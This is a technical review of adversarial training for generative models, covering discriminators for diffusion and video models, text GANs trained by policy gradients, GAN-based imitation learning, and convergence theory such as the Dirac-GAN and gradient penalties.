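*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison. Like Adv-GRPO, its method starts from a trained image model and uses a discriminator built on frozen features such as DINOv2's, but it trains the model by backpropagating through the discriminator. To avoid differentiating through the whole denoising process, it applies the adversarial loss to the model's one-step prediction of the clean image and skips the noisiest steps, where this prediction isn't yet meaningful. It also keeps the original diffusion loss.

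They compared this with the same amount of further training without a discriminator. For DeCo, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 33.27 to 28.59. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers, rose from 0.361 to 0.406, so the improvement didn't come from dropping parts of the data. The original model produced too little fine detail, and adversarial training brought the balance of coarse and fine detail close to that of real photographs. A sharpening filter tuned to add the same amount of detail lowered the distance only to 32.3.

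The improvement depended on how directly the gradient reached the pixels. DeCo outputs pixels, while many other models output a compressed (latent) representation that a separate decoder turns into an image. Lin and colleagues found no comparable gain on two of these latent models. When they perturbed the compressed representation directly, the decoder's response in fine detail was 3.5 to 11 times weaker. Pixel-level gradients should help most with fine texture, since a single score gives little information about which of several hundred thousand values to change.

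Adv-GRPO improved a latent model, Stable Diffusion 3, but this doesn't mean its policy gradient is the better choice for such models, because the two papers use different base models, data and measures. A fair test would apply both gradients to the same generator and discriminator.

Video research uses adversarial training mostly to speed up generation. *One-Forcing* (2026) reviews methods that turn slow diffusion models into generators needing only one or a few steps. Backpropagation suits these generators because the path from noise to output is short. In *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025), the generator produces each frame in one step, and the discriminator judges a 60-second video in segments of about 10 seconds. The generator can therefore learn to make long videos without long real examples, which are scarce.

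These systems also include precautions that fit the theory of perfect discriminators. Several bring the generator close to the data before adversarial training begins. *AAD-1* (2026) first trains its one-step video generator to match the output distribution of an existing model, and *MoGAN* (2025), which improves motion, starts from a model that already produces clear video in a few steps. Many also limit the discriminator's slopes, which practitioners still find worthwhile even if such limits aren't strictly necessary. *MoGAN* uses both the R1 and R2 penalties, and *SeedVR2* (2025), a video restoration method, uses an approximate R1 penalty that avoids the extra computation of differentiating a gradient. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) applies spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights to limit how sharply its output can change.

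Liu and colleagues combine the two gradients in Euphonium. It adds the gradient of a reward model to each denoising step, which steers the sampler towards outputs with higher reward, and then trains with GRPO. On video generation, it converged 1.66 times faster.

### Giving the learner a copy of its reward

In 2019, AI alignment researchers debated whether access to the reward function could prevent errors that come from learning only from samples. If two reward functions agree on every training sample, the samples don't determine which one the designers intended, and a learner trained only on them may follow the wrong one in new situations. Designers often have explicit code for the reward, so one proposal was to place a differentiable copy of it inside the learner's network, where the network could query it freely and perhaps obtain its gradient too.

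One sceptical reply was that the copy would probably make the network harder to train. Another was that the ambiguity would remain, because the planning part of the network would still query the reward only at certain points, so its plans could fit any other reward function that had the same values at those points. The designers could instead seek out the cases where the learner is most uncertain, but they may not know in advance which situations will matter after training.

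The second reply applies even more strongly to pathwise gradients, which give the generator slopes only at its own samples. Two rewards can match in both value and slope at every sample and still differ elsewhere. Slopes do rule out some rewards that values alone would allow, such as the rippled reward in the one-dimensional example. The same ambiguity applies to a GAN's data distribution, because no one has code for it and the discriminator has to learn about it from samples.

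## Generators that choose tokens or act over time

The pathwise gradient needs a derivative at every step from the discriminator's score back to the generator's parameters. This requirement fails when a language model picks a token, or when the actions of a robot or drawing program pass through something with no known derivative. These generators can still learn from the discriminator by policy gradient, but one score then has to guide many separate choices.

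### Where the gradient stops

The two-output generator can be written as a function of noise z, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that outputs A if z is below q and B otherwise. A small increase in q leaves the output unchanged for almost every z, so the derivative of the sample with respect to q is zero almost everywhere, and backpropagation gives no useful gradient. *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for any generator that ends in a step function. Yet the expected reward, q·r(A) + (1 − q)·r(B), has slope r(A) − r(B) with respect to q, because changing q changes how often each output appears. The score-function gradient captures this effect, which the pathwise gradient omits.

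For text, following the discriminator's gradient would mean changing a word slightly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN* that the dictionary probably contains no token corresponding to such a change.

The second break occurs even when actions are continuous. Suppose a policy sets the torques in a robot's joints and the discriminator rates each state-action pair. The discriminator's derivative gives the effect of a small change in torque on the current rating. But the torque also affects the next state, and therefore later ratings. Computing that effect with the chain rule requires the derivative of the next state with respect to the torque, which a real robot or a closed simulator doesn't supply. Training the policy on the derivative of the current rating alone would leave out the effect of each action on later ratings.

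### One verdict for many choices

An image generator takes one action per sample and receives one reward for it, but a text generator takes 20 actions to write a 20-word sentence. If the discriminator judges only the finished sentence, REINFORCE gives all 20 actions the same credit, so a well-chosen word in a bad sentence becomes less likely. These errors cancel on average, but the noise can be large. Suppose a sentence consists of T independent choices, each with its own parameter and each good half the time, and the reward is the fraction of good choices. With the mean reward as a baseline, the gradient estimate for one choice has a standard deviation √(T − 1) times its mean, or about 4.4 times for 20 choices. All of this noise comes from the other 19 choices, so the estimate would be exact if each choice had its own reward.

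Exploration is also harder. A pathwise gradient points towards better images that the generator has never produced, whereas a low score for a sentence doesn't show which other word would have been better. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word sentences, so an untrained generator will almost never write a good one by chance.

Most text GANs therefore begin with maximum-likelihood training, which raises the probability of each real word given the real words before it. This is behavioural cloning for text, and it has the same weakness. When the model continues its own text, early mistakes can lead to contexts that were absent from training, a problem called exposure bias in text generation. Adversarial training seemed a natural remedy because the generator learns from its own samples.

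### Scoring unfinished sequences

SeqGAN's reward is D itself, which the discriminator computes only for finished sequences. To score a token in the middle, SeqGAN takes the sequence up to and including that token, has the current generator complete it N times, and averages the discriminator's scores. This average estimates Q, the expected return, and depends less on any one ending than a single score would. Scoring a sequence of T tokens this way requires N(T − 1) extra completions.

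Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on artificial data from a randomly initialised recurrent network, the oracle. Because the oracle's probabilities are known, they could score generated sequences by their average negative log-likelihood under it, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.736, compared with 9.038 for maximum likelihood training. A policy gradient scored 8.946 with a fixed reward, BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry also judged whether poems were written by humans. They accepted 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of those from maximum likelihood training and 60% of the real ones.

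The changing reward made training sensitive to how often each network was updated. When the generator took many updates for each discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when the discriminator was updated before the generator had changed much.

### Reweighting samples instead of rewarding them

Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, blame much of this instability on the "moving reward signal". If the reward is log D plus an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best generator distribution against a frozen discriminator is proportional to D^(1/τ), so the generator's target moves whenever D does. With their method, MaliGAN, they try to give the generator a fixed target.

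The optimal discriminator satisfies D/(1 − D) = p/q, so weighting the generator's distribution by D/(1 − D) gives the data distribution. In the two-output example, the weights are 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B when q = 0.5, and 0.875 and 1.5 when q = 0.8. The weighted frequency of A is 0.7 in both cases, because the weighted distribution stays the same as the generator changes. MaliGAN draws samples from the generator and raises their log-probability in proportion to these weights. If the samples and weights come from a frozen copy of the generator, full optimisation leads to q = 0.7. Fully optimising a frozen reward D, starting from q = 0.5, would instead make the generator produce only A.

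MaliGAN also divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. If the discriminator scores two samples 0.01 and 0.02, unnormalised rewards produce almost no update, but the normalised weights are about 0.33 and 0.67. A baseline that grows during training then lets the update lower the probability of the worse samples.

With exact weights, the expected gradient is that of maximum likelihood, which one could compute from the data without a discriminator. Any benefit must therefore come from how the discriminator generalises from limited data, or from the normalisation and baseline. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues suggest in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019) that a learned reward may give a smoother signal, because it can rate text that the dataset doesn't cover. MaliGAN's results are consistent with this. On sentences from the Penn Treebank, a small news corpus,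 test perplexity fell from 138.2 after maximum-likelihood training to 125.3. Perplexity is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to each real word, so lower is better. A fuller version of MaliGAN, which at first only completed real sentences and gradually generated more of each one, reached 123.8.

Hjelm and colleagues independently derived the same weights and showed that they apply to a family of divergences. Their boundary-seeking GAN draws several outputs for each value of the noise and normalises the weights among them. On image classification, where the generator outputs a discrete label, its error rate was 26.2%, close to an ordinary classifier's 26.6%. A version that used the discriminator's logit as a REINFORCE reward had an error rate of 27.1%. The method also learned to produce 32-character strings with English-like patterns without any maximum-likelihood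 training, though their quality was poor compared with that of ordinary recurrent models.

### A critic on top of the discriminator

*ACTUAL* (Goyal, Ke and colleagues, 2017) replaces SeqGAN's repeated completions with a third network, a critic. The discriminator scores the finished sequence, and the critic learns to predict that score from the unfinished one. For the last token, the critic's target is the discriminator's score. For every earlier token, the target is the critic's own estimate for the next token, averaged over the generator's choices. This is temporal-difference learning, which is less noisy than learning only from the scores of complete sequences but biased while the critic is inaccurate.

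The reward is the discriminator's score for a finished sentence, while the value of a beginning is the average score of the generator's sentences that start with it. If sentences that begin with "The" average 0.4, the value of that beginning is 0.4. This value rises if the generator learns to write better endings, even when the discriminator stays the same. It also falls if the discriminator becomes stricter while the generator stays the same, but an ordinary critic tracks only changes that come from the generator.

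Goyal and colleagues compute the critic's targets from slowly updated copies of the generator and critic, which keeps the two networks from constantly adjusting to each other's latest changes. They also penalise differences between the critic's estimates for different words, because rare words almost never appear in samples. Both this penalty and pretraining were essential, and without pretraining the generator learned nothing meaningful.

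The gains were small. On the Penn Treebank, the negative log-likelihood per test sequence fell from 152.9 to 149.4. On Chinese poetry, it fell from 32.15 to 31.83 on test data but rose from 29.79 to 32.72 on training data, which suggests that adversarial training mainly reduced overfitting. The best results came from training that kept a maximum-likelihood term. Goyal and colleagues compared the method only with maximum likelihood, so their results don't show whether a critic works better than repeated completions.

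### Acting in an environment

In imitation learning the discriminator can rate every state-action pair, so the policy receives a reward at each step. Ho and Ermon arrived at this design through inverse reinforcement learning. They asked what policy results from inferring a cost function from an expert and then running reinforcement learning on it. If ψ is the penalty that keeps the inferred cost function simple, the resulting policy minimises

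ψ*(d_π − d_E) − H(π)

where d_π and d_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert, ψ* is the Fenchel conjugate of ψ, and H is the policy's entropy. One can therefore match occupancy measures directly, without first solving for the cost.

The choice of the penalty ψ matters because demonstrations are finite. Without a penalty, the policy must match the recorded occupancy measure exactly, so it must avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon choose a ψ that leads to a discriminator. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the resulting objective of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* as minimising JSD(d_π, d_E) − λH(π), where λ weights the entropy term.

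The policy is trained on the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)) with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old ones in the states just visited. This limit is meant to keep a noisy gradient estimate from ruining the policy. It also helps in adversarial training because the discriminator's ratings are reliable only for policies close to the one that produced its training samples.

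Baram and colleagues (2017) approximate the missing derivative by training a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then backpropagate the discriminator's score through the predicted states into the policy. The resulting gradient includes the later consequences of each action and is less noisy than a score-function estimate. However, the model's errors carry over into the gradient, and a model that predicts states well can still have inaccurate derivatives. These errors also multiply over time. If each step's derivative is 10% too large, the derivative across 20 steps is 6.7 times its correct value.

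Drawing programs break the gradient in both ways, because a program chooses among commands and a separate renderer turns them into pixels. *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Ganin et al., 2018) introduced SPIRAL, which trains a policy to issue the commands. A discriminator learns to distinguish finished drawings from real images, and its score is the policy's reward. Training doesn't require examples of programs paired with the images they draw.

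Rewarding only the finished drawing lets the policy make early strokes that look wrong until later strokes complete them. But *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* (2019) reports that rewards this rare limit how long a drawing sequence can be before learning stops working. It instead rewards each stroke for the change in the discriminator's score. With a discount factor of 1, these changes add up to the final score minus the score of the blank canvas, so the best policy is the same as when only the finished drawing is rewarded. An early stroke that looks bad lowers the reward at first, but later strokes can make up for it. This holds for any discriminator that stays fixed during the drawing, even if it rates half-finished canvases inaccurately, though inaccurate ratings would make the feedback less helpful.

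### Text GANs against maximum likelihood

SeqGAN's score under the oracle is a seriously flawed measure of success. It is the average of −log p over generated samples, which amounts to using log p as a fixed reward without an entropy bonus. A generator that always produces the single most probable sequence therefore gets the best possible score.

In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) exploited this flaw by dividing a language model's logits by a temperature below 1. This concentrates probability on likely tokens, which raises quality and lowers diversity. On the oracle task, where SeqGAN had scored 8.74 and the best published GAN 6.91, a maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001. At the lowest temperature, it produced essentially one sequence.

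A fair comparison therefore has to measure diversity too. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's samples resemble one another, so lower values mean more diversity. Results on a corpus of news sentences, using sequences of up to five words, were:

| Model | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
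| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Maximum likelihood beats LeakGAN, a successor to SeqGAN, on both measures. SeqGAN and MaliGAN have lower quality but more diversity than maximum likelihood, so these figures alone don't show which is better. Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and compared whole curves of quality against diversity. Maximum likelihood gave better quality than the GANs at every level of diversity. It also beat a GAN they built from the best published techniques, even though they tried 300 settings for the GAN and only a sixth as many for maximum likelihood. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found maximum likelihood best on measures that cover both properties.

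The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and the best GANs were those with the smallest learning rates and long pretraining. Much of the apparent gain in quality thus came from lost diversity, and lowering the sampling temperature makes the same trade without adversarial training. Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias did less harm than the optimisation problems of adversarial training, which was meant to correct it.

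*Training Language GANs from Scratch* offered a partial answer with ScratchGAN, a model that uses no maximum-likelihood training. Its discriminator is a recurrent network that judges every unfinished sentence, so the generator receives a reward of 2D − 1 after each word. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also used very large batches to average out the noise in REINFORCE, and regularised the discriminator to stop it from memorising the data. The larger batches helped most. Training did not collapse in any of 50 runs that differed only in their random seed.

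ScratchGAN reached a Fréchet embedding distance, a text version of the Fréchet inception distance, of 0.015 on the news corpus, compared with 0.084 for a model like SeqGAN without pretraining. On a larger corpus from Wikipedia, it scored slightly better than maximum likelihood on the same measure. But its perplexity on held-out news was 154, against 42 for maximum likelihood, so it gave real words a probability about 3.7 times lower on average. Perplexity favours models trained to minimise it, but a gap this large suggests that ScratchGAN missed much of the variety in real text. ScratchGAN showed that policy gradients can train a text GAN without pretraining, but its results gave no reason to prefer one to a model trained by maximum likelihood.

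These experiments used small recurrent networks. Their weak results don't rule out gains for today's language models, which start from far better policies. The experiments do show that a higher quality score proves little unless diversity is also measured.

### Making token choice differentiable

Sampling a token is equivalent to adding independent random noise gᵢ, from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to each logit ℓᵢ and picking the largest sum. The noise no longer depends on the generator's parameters, so only the picking blocks the gradient. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces it with a smooth version:

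yᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The result is a mixture of tokens instead of a single one. As the temperature τ falls towards zero, the mixture approaches a single token, but the gradient becomes noisier. A straight-through estimator passes only the most heavily weighted token to the next network, but uses the mixture's derivative to compute the gradient. This gradient is biased because it belongs to a different function from the one that produced the output.

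Researchers applied the relaxation to text GANs as early as 2016. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) tested it on a modern language model with a fixed reward. The model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. The reward model used the same base model as the generator, Qwen3-4B, with a small classifier that Nel trained on 5,000 labelled reviews and then froze. Each method was trained for 250 steps with an effective batch size of 16 and a limit of 64 generated tokens per review. The objective was the reward minus 0.1 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model.

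| Method | Average reward on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through tokens | 0.763 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 |
| GRADE with token mixtures | 0.590 |
| PPO | 0.510 |

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is an actor-critic method that limits the size of each policy update. Nel attributes the result to less noisy gradients in the straight-through version, which had a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE. These figures don't account for the size of the gradients, so they don't show how much clearer the signal was. With mixtures alone, the gradients sometimes exploded.

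The higher reward also came with a much larger change to the model. The straight-through version's divergence from the original model was about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's stayed near zero. If this is the same divergence as in the objective, the penalty was about 1.1, far more than the 0.146 advantage in reward, and REINFORCE did better on the objective that both methods were meant to maximise. Nel does not report how the change affected fluency or diversity. The significance tests compare rewards from late training steps instead of separate runs. The temperature had also fallen only from 2.0 to about 1.8 by the end, so the experiment provides little evidence about the low temperatures at which mixtures resemble real tokens.

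### Whether relaxation would work with a changing reward

A co-trained discriminator would create a problem that Nel's frozen reward model doesn't have. Real text has one token at each position, so a discriminator that receives mixtures of tokens can identify generated text by checking for mixtures, without learning anything about language. Goyal and colleagues raise this objection to earlier GANs that trained on continuous outputs, though they note that a Wasserstein GAN could still get a useful gradient.

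Straight-through tokens remove this giveaway but depend on slopes that the discriminator's training doesn't control. Let y be the share of token A in a mixture of A and B, and suppose the reward is 1 for pure A and 0 for pure B. The functions y and 6y² − 4y³ − y both fit these values. The first has a slope of 1 at both ends, so the straight-through gradient pushes the generator towards A. The second has a slope of −1 at both ends, so the gradient pushes it towards B, the worse token. Training the discriminator only on pure tokens gives no reason to expect the first function rather than the second. A frozen reward model has the same problem, but its slopes stay fixed, so one can check before training the generator whether they point in a useful direction, whereas a co-trained discriminator's slopes can change at every update.

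The older experiments are discouraging. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried a Wasserstein loss with a straight-through gradient for ScratchGAN and reported that it failed. In Hjelm and colleagues' classification test, a Wasserstein GAN with a continuous approximation had an error rate of 72.3%, compared with 26% to 28% for their policy-gradient methods. Both experiments used much weaker generators than Qwen3-4B, and neither tested Nel's exact method, so the evidence is only indirect.

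On the other hand, a less noisy gradient could be more valuable when the reward changes, because the generator would need fewer samples to respond to each new discriminator. But moving fast helps the generator only if the discriminator keeps up. A generator that moves as far from its starting point as Nel's did would soon leave the region where the discriminator's ratings are reliable. The method also requires the discriminator to share the generator's vocabulary and accept its token vectors, which rules out a discriminator that returns only scores.

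Nel didn't test a co-trained discriminator. A direct test would be to train the same language model once with each kind of gradient, against discriminators updated on the same schedule, and compare diversity as well as quality.

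## Whether training converges

Even with a good gradient estimate, a generator may never settle, because each of its updates changes the reward the discriminator gives next. Convergence also has several meanings, and a method can satisfy one but not another.

### What convergence can mean

Last-iterate convergence means that the networks' parameters approach a limit as training goes on. Average-iterate convergence requires only that the average of the strategies from all rounds approaches a limit, so the networks themselves may keep changing forever. Either kind is local if it holds only when training starts close enough to the limit, and global if it holds from any starting point.

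If training converges, it may reach only a stationary point, where all the gradients are zero but a small change to one network's parameters might still lower its loss. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither network's loss can be lowered by a small change to its own parameters while the other network stays fixed. Neither kind of point guarantees that the generator matches the data.

The speed of convergence also differs between results. At a linear rate, each step multiplies the remaining error by a constant factor below 1. At a rate of 1/√t, which is much slower, making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

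### Policy gradients on a fixed reward

In the tabular case, a policy has one parameter for each state-action pair, and a softmax turns these into action probabilities. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that under gradient ascent the current policy's value converges to the highest possible value in every state, even though the objective isn't concave. The proof assumes exact gradients, a small enough learning rate and a starting distribution that includes every state.

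The proof first shows that no update lowers the value of any state. Since the values are bounded, they must approach a limit. Agarwal and colleagues then rule out a suboptimal limit by showing that it would contradict the way gradient ascent moves the parameters.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) strengthens the result to a rate of 1/t, but the constants can be enormous. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems in which the method needs exponential time to get even moderately close to the optimum. Progress is slow when the best action has probability near zero, because the gradient for an action is proportional to its probability. The natural policy gradient corrects this by rescaling the update according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy. Agarwal and colleagues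 show that it gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates.

These guarantees don't carry over directly to policies that share parameters between actions. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that the expected reward can have exponentially many suboptimal local maxima even when the policy is a softmax over linear functions of features. So a fixed reward doesn't guarantee that a neural network will reach the best policy.

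The tabular proof starts from steady improvement in the reward. That improvement is lost when the reward changes, because the discriminator's update lowers the generator's reward after the generator's own update raises it. A convergence proof for adversarial training therefore has to use some other quantity that improves throughout.

### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a GAN with only two parameters, θ and ψ. It is called the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. Every real data point is at 0, and the generator always outputs θ. The discriminator gives x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely real". The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

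In the simplest version, the generator's reward is the score ψθ itself. If the discriminator is frozen at ψ = 0.5, the reward has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the generator moves 0.05 to the right at every step. Starting from −1, it reaches the data after 20 steps and continues past them to 4 after 100 steps. It never stops, because the reward always increases with θ. The same is true of the reward under the standard GAN losses, so no θ is optimal there either.

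If both networks learn at the same time with learning rate h, the updates are

θ_new = θ + hψ

ψ_new = ψ − hθ

The discriminator lowers its score on the side where the generator is. Squaring and adding the two lines gives

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

The pair therefore spirals away from the equilibrium. At h = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. At h = 0.01, the same amount of movement takes 1,000 steps, during which the squared distance grows by about 10%.

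If the discriminator instead updates using the generator's new position, the quantity θ² + hθψ + ψ² stays exactly constant. The pair then neither diverges nor converges but follows a closed ellipse, returning to roughly the same place about every 63 steps at h = 0.1.

Mescheder and colleagues attribute the cycle to the discriminator's slope, ψ. The discriminator gets steeper as the generator approaches the data, so it is steepest when the generator arrives, and the steep slope pushes the generator past the data. At θ = 0, the real and generated samples coincide and every ψ gives the same loss, so nothing moves the discriminator back to zero slope.

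The generator in this example could also be a reinforcement learner. If it outputs θ plus random noise and follows the score-function gradient, its expected update is still hψ, because the reward is linear in the output. Sampling would make the cycle noisy but would not eliminate it.

### How a gradient penalty stops the cycle

A gradient penalty adds the missing pull on the discriminator's slope ψ towards zero. Subtracting γψ²/2 from the discriminator's objective, where γ now sets the strength of the penalty, adds −hγψ to its update.

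One can see the effect in the eigenvalues of the training dynamics near the equilibrium. They describe what happens when the steps are very small. A negative real part means that the distance shrinks, a positive one means that it grows, and an imaginary part means that the pair rotates. Let f be the function that turns a score into a loss, with f(t) = t in the linear version above. For the standard GAN loss, f′(0) = 1/2 and f″(0) = −1/4. Mescheder and colleagues derive these eigenvalues:

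| Training method | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | ± f′(0) i |
| Gradient penalty of strength γ | −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²) |
| Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to all samples | f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)²) |

Without regularisation the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so the dynamics only rotate. Any positive γ makes both real parts negative. In the linear version with γ = 1 and learning rate h = 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by about 9% per step on average and falls to roughly a ten-thousandth in 100 steps. The learning rate must still be small enough, which in this example means below γ. Otherwise the outward drift from finite steps outweighs the penalty.

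A penalty can also be too strong. In the linear version, the rotation disappears at γ = 2, where both eigenvalues are −1. At γ = 10 they are about −0.1 and −9.9. One direction then converges ten times more slowly than at γ = 2, because the discriminator is so flat that it gives the generator little gradient. Under the standard loss, noise has a similar effect to a penalty, but it has no such effect in the linear version, where f″(0) = 0.

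*Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) points out that the convergence is global for the Dirac-GAN. For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove only local convergence, with a penalty at either real samples (R1) or generated ones (R2). The proof requires that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from that match.

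Other remedies do worse on the Dirac-GAN. The non-saturating loss converges with infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly. A Wasserstein GAN fails to converge if the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per round, because the best ψ jumps from one extreme to the other whenever θ changes sign. WGAN-GP, a variant that pushes the slope towards 1, also fails to converge because the slope at the equilibrium should be 0. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP still works well in practice, but do not settle why.

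The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case because its data all sit at a single point. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved in 2017 that unregularised GANs converge locally when the data and the generator both have probability densities, under some further assumptions. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the Dirac-GAN is nevertheless typical, because images lie near a low-dimensional surface and the discriminator can keep a nonzero gradient pointing off that surface. Even when the data have a density, the eigenvalues can lie close to the imaginary axis if the data are tightly concentrated, and training then needs impractically small learning rates.

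### Two learning rates

Another approach is to let the discriminator learn faster than the generator, so that the generator always trains against a discriminator close to the best response. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, borrowed this idea from actor-critic theory, in which the critic has to learn faster than the actor.

Let a(n) be the generator's learning rate at step n and b(n) the discriminator's. Each rate must fall towards zero, slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. The ratio a(n)/b(n) must also go to zero. For example, a(n) = n^(−0.9) and b(n) = n^(−0.6) satisfy these conditions, and after a million steps the generator's rate is about 1/63 of the discriminator's.

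The theorem also requires that for each fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a point that varies smoothly with the generator, and that the generator settles if the discriminator stays at that point. Under these conditions, and with smooth gradients and bounded parameters, both networks converge. Heusel and colleagues note that with equal time scales, one can prove only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution.

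A faster discriminator helps only if its best response exists and changes smoothly as the generator changes. The unregularised Dirac-GAN breaks this condition. Whenever θ isn't 0, a steeper discriminator is always better, so there is no best response. Mescheder and colleagues found that two time scales didn't help there. A gradient penalty restores the condition. In the linear version, the best response becomes ψ = −θ/γ, and a generator facing it moves straight to 0 without circling.

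Heusel and colleagues call the limit a local Nash equilibrium, but their conditions don't quite guarantee that. Take the game

V(θ, ψ) = −θ²/2 + 2θψ − ψ²/2

in which the generator lowers V and the discriminator raises it. The discriminator's best response is ψ = 2θ, which turns V into 1.5θ², so the generator settles at θ = 0. But if the discriminator is then frozen at ψ = 0, V becomes −θ²/2, and the generator gains by moving in either direction. The pair is stable only because the discriminator responds. Such a point is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader's strategy is the best one once the follower has responded, as with a performatively optimal policy.

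### GANs without a Nash equilibrium

Some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. If the generator can match the data exactly, then the matching generator and a constant discriminator form an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) show in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that an equilibrium may not exist when the generator is too limited to match the data. They note that common regularisation methods deliberately limit the generator in this way.

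One of their examples is easy to follow in one dimension. The data come from a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The generator also produces a bell curve and can put its centre anywhere, but its standard deviation can't exceed 1. The closest it can get to the data is a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The optimal discriminator's logit is then

−0.69 + 0.375x²

The discriminator rates points far from 0 higher because the generator produces them too rarely. The generator can't spread out further, but it can move its whole curve. Shifting the centre from 0 to 1 raises its average logit from −0.32 to 0.06 and also raises its minimax reward. So the best available generator isn't a best response to its own optimal discriminator. No other generator can be in equilibrium either, because in a zero-sum game the generator's equilibrium strategy must also do best against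 an optimal discriminator.

Whether a Nash equilibrium exists depends on how the generator is restricted. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that one exists for two kinds of Wasserstein GAN when the generator's output must be more spread out than the data, rather than less. Intuitively, the discriminator then gives higher scores to points near the centre, where the generator's output is already as concentrated as the restriction allows.

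They also tested whether real training ends at a Nash equilibrium. They trained three standard GANs on handwritten digits and on faces, with 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss couldn't have fallen. In all six cases it fell quickly, and the images lost all their quality. The trained pairs therefore weren't equilibria, although equilibria may have existed that training didn't reach. The results also show that a discriminator can be a very poor reward once it is frozen, even if the generator trained with it was making good images.

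Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a "proximal" equilibrium, in which the discriminator may respond to the generator but is penalized for moving far from its current state. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes a range of these equilibria. A very high penalty prevents any response and gives a Nash equilibrium, while no penalty allows a full response and gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the generator closest to the data is part of a proximal equilibrium. For a generator that can't match the data, a proximal equilibrium is a more suitable goal than a Nash equilibrium.

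### R3GAN and the limits of local convergence

The theory of gradient penalties has influenced recent image GANs. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a model called R3GAN around a loss with a local convergence guarantee. Its discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one:

E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))]

Here D outputs an unrestricted score rather than a probability. An ordinary discriminator may separate all real images from all generated ones with a single boundary, and the generator can then push all its samples just across that boundary wherever it is easiest to cross. Comparing samples in pairs discourages this. Earlier work had shown that the paired loss has no local minima at which the generator omits parts of the data.

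Even when a loss has good minima, gradient steps may not reach them. In the Dirac-GAN, the difference between the two scores is ψθ − ψ·0 = ψθ, so the paired loss produces the same cycle as the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the unregularised paired loss doesn't always converge, and that adding either the R1 or the R2 penalty makes training converge locally.

They then tested the loss on StackedMNIST, a dataset of digit images with 1,000 equally common categories:

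| Loss | Penalties | Categories produced | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary | R1 only | Training diverged | – |

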